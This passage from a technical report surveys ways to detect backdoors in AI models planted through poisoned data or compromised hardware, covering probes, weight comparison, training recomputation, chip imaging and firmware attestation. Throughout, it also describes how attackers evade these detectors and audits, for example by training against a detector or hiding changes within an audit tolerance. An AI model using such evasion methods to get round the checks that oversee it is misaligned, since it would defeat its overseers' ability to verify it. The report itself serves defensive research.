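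Other researchers have found cases where the scanner is less useful. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran it on 18 models whose poisoning affected whole tasks and had no trigger phrase. It flagged none of the models, although the outputs of all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

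This dependence on memorisation is a serious problem for finding hardware backdoors. If an attacker flips bits in the weights, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner could still recognise the trigger if someone supplied it as a candidate, but there is no reason to expect its first two steps to find it. If compromised hardware instead replaced some training examples with poisoned ones, the model might memorise those, and the scanner should work as well as it does on ordinary data poisoning.

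### Reading the activations

Activations can reveal a backdoor when someone uses the trigger, even if the testers don't know what it is. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes a score, w · h, from the list of activations h at one layer, where w is a fixed list of numbers. To choose w, researchers run the model on contrasting pairs of texts and find the direction in which the activations differ. They then score new inputs and look for unusual values.

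MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for sleeper-agent models in 2024. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, although the texts used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

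This is a strong result for monitoring a model in use, but it is less helpful before release, because a probe can react to a trigger only if the trigger appears in an input. The result may also depend on how the backdoor arose. The sleeper agents learned harmful behaviour from examples, and the probe may have picked up signs that the model was about to misbehave. A flipped weight could push a model towards a wrong answer without producing those signs.

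Other methods examine activations in more detail. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding the trigger from the model's internals, knowing only the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they considered only meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, and not arbitrary strings.

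Activation monitoring may work unusually well against WBP, because WBP's trigger produces abnormal activations that a monitor would probably detect if it had a record of normal ones. The paper doesn't test this. DeepVenom would be harder to detect this way, because it activates neurons that already respond to the target class.

### Comparing the weights with a clean model

If a copy of a public model is supposed to be unmodified, an inspector can subtract the original weights from the copy's weights, and any difference is evidence of tampering. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, by changing roughly 5,600 of its weights (about 0.0002%). The altered model predicted the same next token as the original at every position in eight test prompts, but the change to one row of weights was 226 standard deviations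 above the average for its matrix.

After fine-tuning, a difference from the original weights is weak evidence of a backdoor, because harmless training also changes nearly every weight. Tanveer compared the original Llama-3.2-3B with three altered versions: one with a backdoor edited directly into its weights, one that had learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and one that had received harmless fine-tuning.

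| Version | Weight matrices changed | Largest change to a row, in standard deviations | Sampled outputs containing the attacker's target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | 3 | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | not compared |

A test based on unusually large changes flagged all three. The edited version also stood out because only three matrices had changed. An attack during full fine-tuning wouldn't leave that sign, since training would change the other matrices too.

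Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to make the comparison more informative. The method measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless, because they mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated, clean fine-tuned versions of the same model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned versions, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

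z = (s − μ)/σ.

The method never has to run the suspect model. In one backdoored model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" had the highest z of the 49,152 tokens after the method discarded punctuation and short fragments. Khilar counted 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14. In a separate detection test, a version that corrected for differences in the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models.

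An attacker who knows about the detection method can defeat it. When Khilar added the method's score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer picked out the trigger in any of eight models, although the backdoors still worked every time. Larger models may also be harder to inspect. Khilar cites TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works significantly less well on large, complex architectures.

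Bit flips might evade the method without any such effort. When a model trains on poisoned text, the updates strengthen the weights that read the trigger's tokens, which is the trace Khilar looks for. In DeepVenom and WBP, the attacker instead adjusts the trigger to suit a few weights. Those weights might still stand out, because a flip can change a weight far more than fine-tuning usually does. At DeepVenom's default learning rate of 0.00002, 7,500 updates in random directions would typically move a weight by about 0.00002 × √7,500, or 0.002. A flip can move a weight by 0.15, for example from 0.01 to 0.16.

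But typical changes are a poor guide to the largest ones, because 7,500 updates in the same direction could also move the weight by 0.15. A comparison with the starting model can therefore flag such a weight but cannot show that hardware changed it.

### What earlier checkpoints add

Checkpoints saved during training make the comparison much stricter. Because the training algorithm Adam limits each step to roughly the learning rate η, two checkpoints that are k steps apart should satisfy

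|w_later − w_earlier| ≲ kη.

For checkpoints 100 steps apart, the limit is 0.002. A jump of 0.15 is 75 times larger, so training could not plausibly have caused it, even if occasional updates were a few times larger than η. The inspector would not need to know the trigger or have a clean copy of the finished model. The software could compare each checkpoint with the previous one and record only the largest changes, which would take much less storage than keeping every checkpoint.

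This argument relies on how Adam works, and neither *DeepVenom* nor *WBP* reports such a test. An attacker could avoid large jumps by flipping bits in very small weights, since doubling a weight of 0.001 adds only 0.001. Those changes would probably do less, so the attack might need many more of them. Malicious firmware could also spread a larger change over many steps. A higher learning rate, which is usual in pretraining, loosens the limit too. The check would also miss attacks that corrupt activations or replace examples, because their effects reach the weights through ordinary updates.

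Earlier checkpoints can also help investigators find when a backdoor appeared. Once they know a trigger, they can test it on a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then on one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten tests. The date may be only approximate, because a trigger designed for the finished model may work poorly on earlier versions that already contain the flipped bits. The checkpoints must be stored where the suspect hardware cannot alter them.

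### Do detectors for poisoned data find hardware backdoors?

The value of testing finished models depends largely on whether detectors built for poisoned data also find backdoors planted by hardware. Some of the most direct evidence on language models comes from Tanveer's comparison of a model trained on poisoned data with one whose weights were edited. A simplified version of Microsoft's memorisation test produced the attacker's target text in 31 of 39 outputs from the first model, but neither the target nor the trigger from the second. However, the comparison covered only one model of each kind, and Tanveer edited the weights with software after training. Another edited model gave different results, so the method of editing matters too.

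Tanveer also built a scanner that tries rare and special tokens as triggers and checks the outputs for requests to run programs or download files. Without being given the trigger, it labeled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labeled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so it cleared none of the models for use. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it would probably do worse on new ones. It might also miss a trigger made of common words.

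Theory gives a reason to expect the two kinds of backdoor to differ. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns only through the labels on poisoned examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from a set of labelled inputs, a defender with an equally large set can run the same procedure and recognise them about as accurately, even if the attacker has a secret key. The defender needs examples of the trigger, though, and these may be hard to get. The result also excludes backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training or through direct changes to the weights, and hardware could use either route. The proofs that backdoors in certain simple networks are undetectable rely on tampered random numbers. Backdoors planted by flipping bits may still be detectable in practice, but Kaneko's result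 does not guarantee it.

A blind test could answer the question. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers a starting point, with roughly 800 backdoored language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the tester has the weights but not the training data, and knows which kinds of behaviour to worry about. Researchers could add models fine-tuned from the same starting point in five ways:

- with clean data and no tampering;
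- with poisoned data;
- with poisoned examples that a simulated device swaps in during training;
- with planned bit flips during training on clean data;
- with the same number of random bit flips, also on clean data.

The three backdoored groups should have the same target behaviour and similar attack success rates, so that a detector could not do better on one group because its backdoors were stronger. A separate team would receive the models in random order, without knowing how many had backdoors, and would have to fix its methods and thresholds in advance. If a detector found 90% of the poisoned models but only 50% of those with planned flips, about 20 models per group would usually be enough to show the difference. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a larger group of clean models. If a detector flagged none of 60, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about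 5%.

The random flips would show whether a detector recognises backdoors or just damaged weights. In a second round, the inspectors could receive earlier checkpoints, to measure how much these help. In a third, the attackers could study the detectors before planting new backdoors, because Khilar's method failed once the attacker trained against it.

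## Can recomputing the training run expose tampering?

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a weight that jumped too far, but not corrupted activations or swapped examples. To catch those, an auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat the training steps that followed it on trusted machines with the examples the run was supposed to use, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. On this view, a laboratory can check its hardware's work instead of trusting it. Repeating the first few steps would also expose a GPU that saved the correct initial weights but trained from altered ones.

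To recompute a training step, the auditor needs everything that determines it: the weights, the training algorithm's running averages, the batch, the settings and the seed for any random choices. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early recomputation scheme. The trainer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the record for each stage and combines the hashes in a tree, so that any later change to the record would change the hash at the top. After the trainer hands over the top hash, the auditor picks which batches to recompute.

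In principle, a trainer could instead prove cryptographically that it carried out each step correctly, so nobody would need to repeat the work, but such proofs are still far too slow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites a proof system that takes 22 minutes per training step for a small image network with a batch size of 16. The paper's own recomputation method takes about six seconds.

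### Proof-of-Learning

The best-known scheme comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it, and they also wanted companies to be able to check work done on other people's computers. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, with a list of the examples in each batch. The verifier starts from the saved weights W_t, repeats the k steps to get W′_(t+k), and accepts the segment if

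distance(W_(t+k), W′_(t+k)) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ allows for small differences between machines. Jia and colleagues measured these differences by training a small image classifier twice from the same initial weights with the same batches. They expressed the gap as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was about 0.1% after one step and 96% after the full 78,000 steps, so the repeat was almost as different from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings meant to make training repeatable reduced the final gap to 57%, but they made training much slower, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and did not reduce the gap for a larger network. The verifier therefore has to check short segments. To save effort, it checks only the largest changes in each epoch, on the assumption that a forger would have to make large changes.

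An overlapping team later broke the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). In their first attack, a forger draws a straight line from invented starting weights to the stolen model, saves closely spaced points along it as checkpoints, and claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, and they end up within δ of the next checkpoint because the checkpoints are so close together. This works even if the verifier checks every segment. In a second attack, the forger includes five large, genuine updates in each epoch and fakes the rest, so a verifier who checks only the five largest finds nothing wrong. Making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update stopped every known attack on the tolerance, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new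 ones.

A laboratory checking its own machines chooses the learning rate itself, so the first forgery would not fool it, but the underlying weaknesses still matter. As a rough estimate, 100 steps in random directions at DeepVenom's learning rate of 0.00002 would move each of VGG16's 138 million or so weights by about 0.0002, and the whole set by a distance of about 2.3. A bit flip that changes one weight by 0.15 lengthens that movement by only 0.2%, so a verifier looking for the largest updates would have no reason to pick that segment. Even if the verifier picked it, the flip would cause a mismatch of only 6% of the segment's movement, or about 0.1% in a model with 400 billion weights. A loose tolerance would accept a mismatch that small. Comparing the weights one by one, as in the checkpoint test described earlier, avoids the problem.

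### Checking training runs for governments

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the idea so that governments could check whether companies, or other governments, were following agreed rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would pause at random moments, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to storage and record a hash of it. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask for the transcript behind each hash. They would then have parts of the training rerun on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection that could leak secrets.

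Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know what weights the chips will record. This would make a false transcript much harder to construct afterwards. Shavit leaves open how to make transcripts provably hard to fake, and expects inspectors to rely partly on tests they keep secret.

Shavit's proposal relies on trusted chips to check a developer who may be dishonest, whereas a laboratory worried about compromised hardware needs to check the chips. The logging depends on firmware that the chip itself identifies through attestation, and Shavit excludes supply-chain attacks on that firmware from the paper's scope. The trusted cluster is more useful to such a laboratory. It repeats only a sample of the work, so it could be much smaller than the original cluster, and the laboratory could choose the new cluster's chips for trustworthiness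 instead of speed.

Both schemes accept that the two results will not match exactly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that laboratories make training exactly repeatable. No tolerance would then be needed, and any difference, however small, would mean that something had gone wrong.

### Rechecking only the last layers

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks a language model while it trains. After a step, the trainer reports the new weights together with the batch and settings. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights, keeps the early layers fixed and recomputes the update for the last layers only. If W^(r) stands for the weights in those last layers, v for the auditor's version and p for the trainer's, the auditor accepts the step when

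‖W^(r)_(t+1,v) − W^(r)_(t+1,p)‖₂ < ε.

The left-hand side is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The auditor sets ε by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary.

This saves time because the backward pass starts at the last layer, so the auditor can stop it early. The backward pass normally accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in a training step, which is consistent with the paper's best result, a check three times as fast as the step.

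Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on an H100. The attacker poisoned a share of the batch so that a trigger would make the model refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on 69% to 88% of triggered requests, though the models also refused 15% to 46% of requests without the trigger. Making models comply with harmful requests required poisoning a much larger share of the batch.

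In three of the four models, checking just the final layer revealed a clear difference once about 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the Llama model, this took 50%, but checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts of poisoning. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times that of a single poisoned step. The paper reports these results as ratios of distances, not how often a fixed threshold would catch an attack or raise a false alarm. It also doesn't test below 10%, but a device that replaced all the examples on one GPU in 1,000 would poison only 0.1% of the batch.

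The method was designed to catch poisoned batches, and it could miss a flipped bit in an early layer. Suppose the flip occurs at the end of a step, after the GPU has computed the gradients. The auditor compares only the last layers, which still match exactly. At the next step, the auditor starts from the trainer's reported weights, which already include the flip, so both sides compute with the same altered weight and the check can no longer detect it.

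If the flip occurs just before the forward pass, the auditor has one chance to detect it, because the altered weight changes the activations that reach the last layers and therefore their update. But a good backdoor hardly affects clean examples, so the difference in the update may stay below ε.

The auditor cannot just add the early layers to the comparison, because honest training changes them too, and calculating by how much requires the full backward pass. With little compute, the auditor could catch a large flip by checking these layers against the limit given earlier on how far Adam can move a weight in one step. Detecting smaller or more gradual changes would still require recomputing the whole step.

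### How many steps to recheck

Recomputing every step in full would double the cost of training, so auditors have to take a sample. If an attacker tampers with k steps and the auditor rechecks a randomly chosen fraction f of the run, each altered step has a 1 − f chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If ten steps were altered, an auditor who rechecks 1% of the run has about a 10% chance of catching at least one. The auditor would have to recheck about 26% for a 95% chance. The table applies the formula to attacks described earlier, assuming that the auditor can recognise every altered step.

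| Attack | Altered steps | Share to recheck for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A single change to the weights | 1 | 95% |
| The WBP attack on VGG16, one flip at a time | 27 | 10.5% |
| Enough swapped text on one GPU for a simple backdoor | 105 | 2.8% |
| Bit flips in activations, in a tenth of the batches | 782 | 0.4% |

Sampling therefore works well against attacks that rely on constant interference, such as the attacks on activations, but poorly against a few precise edits to the weights. Shavit's sampling problem is easier because a forbidden training run leaves traces on every chip it uses. Among 100,000 chips, roughly 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding evidence of a run that occupied about 4,000 H100s for a year.

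Attackers can lower the chance of detection by concentrating the tampering. Auditors recheck whole segments between checkpoints, so their chance of catching it depends on how many segments are affected. If each segment has 100 steps, 105 consecutive altered steps usually fall into two segments. The auditor would then have to recheck 78% of the run, instead of 2.8% if the altered steps were spread out. Shorter segments help the auditor but require more checkpoints. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a model with 400 billion weights takes up 4.8 terabytes.

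*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed for rechecking. The trainer commits to a hash of each epoch's checkpoints on a public ledger. Random numbers generated after the commitment then determine which segments the verifier will recheck. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the earlier selections. Because the draw happens after the epoch has been trained, compromised hardware cannot be set to tamper only with steps that will go unchecked. A run that passes through its data only once, as is often the case for language models, would need to divide the data into shorter periods and make a draw after each.

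*SciCheck* measures each mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, instead of using the fixed tolerance that Fang and colleagues exploited. It stores the weights at the start and end of every segment. The auditor should confirm that each segment starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with, or an attacker could change them in between. Comparing hashes is enough, so the auditor can check this for the whole run. The auditor should also fully recompute the last segment every time, since a single edit to the final weights would otherwise probably go undetected.

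### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh et al., 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −65,504, because the format cannot represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

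GPUs split a large sum among many small circuits and combine the partial totals, and different GPU models do this differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) filled a 100-by-100 matrix with the value 0.01 and added up the squares of all 10,000 entries, for which the exact answer is 1. An A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, though neither chip was faulty. The results differ by less than one part in a million, but each training step builds on the last, so small differences grow.

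The same paper shows that an attacker can exploit differences this small. Möller and colleagues chose a picture for each attack on one of three ordinary image classifiers. They adjusted the model's weights until it was almost undecided between two labels for that picture, then flipped a few bits or reordered some weights until two types of GPU gave different answers. The attack succeeded about 94% of the time or more on almost every pair of the five GPU types tested, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The trigger is the type of chip that runs the model, so an investigator who tested the same picture on another type of GPU would see the correct label.

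This attack alters a finished model and needs access to its weights. One step of further training on clean data removed the backdoor in at least 94% of cases. The attack is therefore not evidence that rounding differences during training could teach a model to respond to a trigger. However, auditors who set a tolerance assume that a mismatch is harmless if it is tiny, and the attack undermines that assumption.

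An attacker might also deliberately stay within the auditor's tolerance. Suppose the auditor allows a mismatch of up to 0.1% of the distance the weights move in each segment. A compromised chip could push the weights that far in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments and pass every check, because the auditor always restarts from the altered checkpoint. The pushes would add up to the distance the weights move in one segment. Nobody has tested whether this is enough to plant a backdoor, and the attacker would still have to know which direction to push.

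### Identical chips or different ones?

An auditor can avoid rounding differences by using the same type of chip as the trainer, as Seddik and colleagues assume. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results every time they repeated a run on the same type of GPU with the software set to be repeatable. But if every chip of that type contains the same trojan, the auditor's chips may tamper with the same step in the same way. The weights would then match, and the auditor would approve a backdoored model. With a different type of chip, the trojan would not recur, but the results would not match exactly even without tampering, so the auditor would again have to allow for small differences.

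How serious this dilemma is depends on the attack. Rowhammer flips are specific to one machine's memory, so they would not recur in the trusted cluster. Malicious firmware on a few servers would not recur either, provided the auditor's machines did not receive the same update. Recomputing the run on identical chips from a separate, well-guarded delivery would expose most of the attacks that seem feasible today. The dilemma remains for a trojan in the chip's design or malicious firmware from the manufacturer, and these are the compromises a laboratory can do least about.

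### Making different chips agree

Researchers have found several ways to make different chips produce exactly the same results. Srivastava and colleagues do the arithmetic in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the small differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, just as 0.12349999 rounds to 0.123 but 0.12350001 rounds to 0.124. The trainer records which way it rounded in these close cases, and the auditor copies those choices.

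The researchers trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. In every pairing, the trainer and auditor ended with exactly the same weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with the choices recorded, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If the final results differ, the two sides can search their saved hashes for the first checkpoint where the hashes differ.

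The method would require a lot of storage and computation for large models. The GPT-2 log took up 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate a trillion tokens would produce 35 petabytes, and bigger models would produce more. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Rounding more coarsely eliminated even those corrections in both tasks, which suggests that some runs might not need a log at all. The higher precision is harder to avoid. Large models train mostly in 16-bit formats because GPUs have special circuits for them. On the A100 and H100, these circuits do some calculations at least ten times faster than the general-purpose ones.

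The log also comes from the suspect hardware. A malicious chip could choose which way to round in doubtful cases, and the auditor would copy those choices from the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives an attacker too little freedom to insert a chosen backdoor, because every available choice still comes from training on the correct data. They leave a full analysis to later work.

*Verde* (2025) instead uses RepOps, a software library that performs common operations in a fixed order on any hardware. If two chips do the same additions in the same order and round each one in the standard way, they get the same answer, so no log is needed. However, the software can no longer use whichever order is fastest on each chip. Badash and colleagues warn that enforcing repeatability in such ways often slows training significantly.

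Hawkeye leaves the training run unchanged and imitates the matrix circuits of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU. To build it, its developers sent carefully chosen numbers through the circuits to find out in what order they add, how they round and how much precision they keep in intermediate results. Hawkeye exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on three generations of GPU and in three number formats. The auditor only has to know which GPU did the original work.

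This is the most promising result for hardware trust because it offers a way out of the dilemma. A CPU from another manufacturer can calculate exactly what a sound NVIDIA chip should have produced, and a trojan in the NVIDIA chip cannot affect that calculation. A trojan that activates only under rare conditions would probably stay dormant while researchers studied the chip to learn how to imitate it, so the imitation would not include the trojan's effects.

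Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in training. An auditor would also have to reproduce the other functions and the order in which the software combines the results. CPUs are much slower than GPUs at this work, so an auditor could recheck only a small part of a large run on CPUs. Hawkeye therefore makes each check more reliable, but the auditor would still have to rely on sampling, which is most likely to miss an attacker's most efficient option, a few well-chosen edits.

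### A test at scale

Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches between different GPUs, but their models were thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, and they left training on many GPUs at once to future work. In a large run, the result also depends on the order in which the cluster adds up gradients from thousands of GPUs, so the software would have to fix or record that order. The auditor could use a smaller cluster. About 80 H100s would have just enough memory to train a model with 400 billion weights, and they could process each batch a part at a time, as long as they added the gradients in the original order.

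A convincing test would train a language model with tens of billions of weights on at least a thousand GPUs. A separate team would make secret changes to some of the steps:

- flip a planned bit in an early layer;
- swap the examples on one GPU;
- push the gradients slightly in one direction over many steps;
- make every GPU of one type return the same wrong product when a rare pattern of numbers appears.

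The auditors would recheck randomly chosen segments twice, first on identical GPUs and then on another maker's chips or with a CPU program like Hawkeye. They would report how many altered and unaltered segments failed to match, and how much the logging and rechecking added to the cost of the run. The fourth change should pass the first check and fail the second. If all the unaltered segments matched bit for bit, auditors would not need a tolerance, and the main question would be how much of a run a laboratory could afford to recheck. If they matched only approximately, the attackers should get a second round to try to plant a working backdoor without exceeding the tolerance.

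Some segments would probably fail without any tampering, because an exact check would also flag any silent data corruption in the segments it sampled. Rerunning the failed step on the original machine would help distinguish these accidents from a trojan, which should trigger again on the same inputs.

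## Can the chips and firmware be checked?

Recomputation can catch a chip that returns wrong results, but only after training has started and only in the steps that auditors recheck. To find tampering before training starts, a laboratory can test how chips behave, measure their power use and timing, or take some apart and photograph the circuits. For firmware, it can rely on digital signatures and signed reports from the devices.

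### Testing and measuring chips

In a functional test, engineers feed inputs to a chip and compare its outputs with the correct ones. This works well for manufacturing defects, which usually affect many inputs. But a trojan's designer can choose a trigger so rare that tests will almost certainly miss it. If only one particular 128-bit pattern activates the trojan, testers who try 10^15 random patterns a second will need about 10^16 years, on average, to find it.

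Testers can look for side effects instead. Extra circuitry draws a little power even while inactive, and it may delay the signals that pass through it. Testers usually compare the suspect chip with one known to be clean. But clean chips also differ slightly from each other, and that variation can hide a small trojan. If clean chips differ in power use by about 1% and the trojan adds 0.01%, testers would have to average measurements from tens of thousands of suspect chips, and as many clean ones, to detect the difference.

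Clean chips may also be impossible to get. If a foundry tampered with only some of its output, testers could measure a few chips, take them apart to confirm that they were clean, and keep the measurements as a reference. But if the chip's designer or the supplier of a circuit block inserted the trojan, it is in the design file and every chip. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evil from Within* that formal verification doesn't help then either, because the malicious company would be carrying it out.

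### Photographing the circuit

To check a chip against its design, inspectors grind or etch away layers, photograph what remains with a scanning electron microscope, and use software to compare the pictures with the layout file. This destroys the chip, so they can inspect only a sample. X-ray and infrared methods leave the chip intact, but so far they either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail.

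*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) uses public images of four chips whose smallest features range from 90 to 28 nanometres. Designers build such chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. An earlier team had swapped a few cells in each chip as stand-ins for trojans, then failed to detect some of the swaps in the 28-nanometre chip.

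In the images, each cell appears as a pattern of bright dots, which are its vertical electrical connections. Dorschel and colleagues aligned 50 examples of each type of cell and kept the dots that appeared in most of them. They then flagged any cell whose dots matched a different type better than the type in the design file. The method found every planted swap in all four chips. It raised fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the chips, but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright blemishes looked like connections.

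But the earlier team had not chosen its swaps to be hard to see, whereas a careful attacker would pick two cells that look alike and do different things. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with equal width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical dot patterns in the 28-nanometre library, one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre library. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. In tests of swaps between the identical pairs, their method missed most of the swaps.

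Two or three such swaps can be enough for an attack. In the layout of a small open-source processor, the researchers replaced two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version, and every program then ran with full privileges. The swaps added no circuitry or wires. The researchers did not manufacture these processors, but they already had images of nearly all the cells involved. The change would become obvious as soon as a program did something it should not be allowed to. A trojan that activated only on a trigger would need many more swaps.

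Designers can easily avoid the lookalike cells, because anyone with images of a cell library can find them in advance. But an attacker at the foundry could still change the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and ordinary images might not show it. Leading AI chips also have much smaller features than any of the four chips in this study. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to defend layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

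A laboratory that buys GPUs doesn't have the layout files, so the chip's designer would have to do the comparison or share some of its most closely guarded information. The laboratory could still compare the chips with each other, which might reveal a trojan present in some of them but not one present in all.

### How small a trojan can be

Warnecke and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial AI accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The trojan sits where the accelerator loads a model's weights into its own memory. It checks which address each block of weights comes from and substitutes altered values for weights from chosen addresses.

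Changing 30 weights was enough to plant a backdoor in a model that recognises traffic signs. When a patch covered 6.25% of the picture, the model misread a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as without the trojan. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger but no slower. Because the model file never changes, inspecting it cannot reveal the backdoor. Comparing many of the chip's answers with those of the same model running in software might reveal it.

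A chip's maker does not know which models customers will run on it, so the attack has two stages. Someone inserts a programmable trojan during design or manufacture. Later, an attacker who has obtained the model works out the new values and loads them into the trojan.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the circuitry further by splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip. The altered model has up to three neurons that respond unusually strongly to the trigger. A trojan in the chip monitors a few bits of those activations and changes the model's output when it detects the response. On other hardware, the model classifies even triggered pictures correctly, so it passes tests for backdoors. The attack succeeded every time on three image datasets, and the trojan added as little as 0.01% to area and power. Amgain and colleagues argue that functional tests and power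 measurements would not find the trojan, but they did not run any. They restrict their claims to specialised accelerators and exclude GPUs.

Both trojans act during inference. During training, the weights keep changing, so a fixed list of replacement values would soon be out of date. A trojan that acted during training would also have to alter the stored copy of the weights. If it replaced values only in the chip's working memory, the gradients would be slightly wrong, but the software would still apply them to the correct stored weights.

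Space on the chip is probably not the main obstacle. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and 0.24% of that is about 190 million, roughly as many as a whole desktop processor had in 2005. Getting current information to the trojan is harder. A programming interface like the one Warnecke and colleagues propose would make this possible, but only for someone with access to the machine during the training run.

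### What signatures and attestation prove

Firmware is easier to check than a circuit because it is a file. When a manufacturer releases an update, it computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The device computes the hash of the file it receives, checks the signature against that hash using the matching public key, and installs the update only if the signature is valid. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The approved file may still contain flaws, or malicious code that an insider added before signing.

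Secure boot repeats this kind of check every time a device starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. This catches firmware that an attacker wrote directly to the storage chip, bypassing the update process. It does not stop someone from exploiting a flaw in properly signed software once the device is running.

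Attestation lets another computer check what a device has started. As the device boots, it records a hash of each piece of firmware. The computer doing the checking, called the verifier, sends it a new random number, and the device returns

report = Sign_K(hashes, random number),

where K is a private key stored in the chip. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's maker, then compares the hashes with those of approved firmware. The random number prevents an attacker from sending an old report again. If nobody else has the key and the part of the chip that records the hashes works properly, a valid report proves that the device loaded approved firmware.

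### Failures of the firmware checks

Server maker Supermicro took three attempts to repair the update check on its BMCs. Each update file contained a table listing the parts that the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that table. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains that an attacker could alter the table so that the BMC checked an untouched copy of the original firmware but installed something else. The attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, but could then keep control of both the BMC and the server. One affected board had an advertised "root of trust", a protected starting point for secure boot, but its start-up check covered only the first programs to run, so the board accepted a modified operating system.

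Supermicro released its first fix in January 2025. Ivanov's team at the security company Binarly bypassed that fix and the next one. In *Have you patched?* (2026), Ivanov concludes that the third set of patches, from January 2026, solves the problem, but he has two reservations. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on one board the new check runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already had full control might bypass it. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Supermicro tells owners of all affected boards to install an update, without which their servers remain vulnerable.

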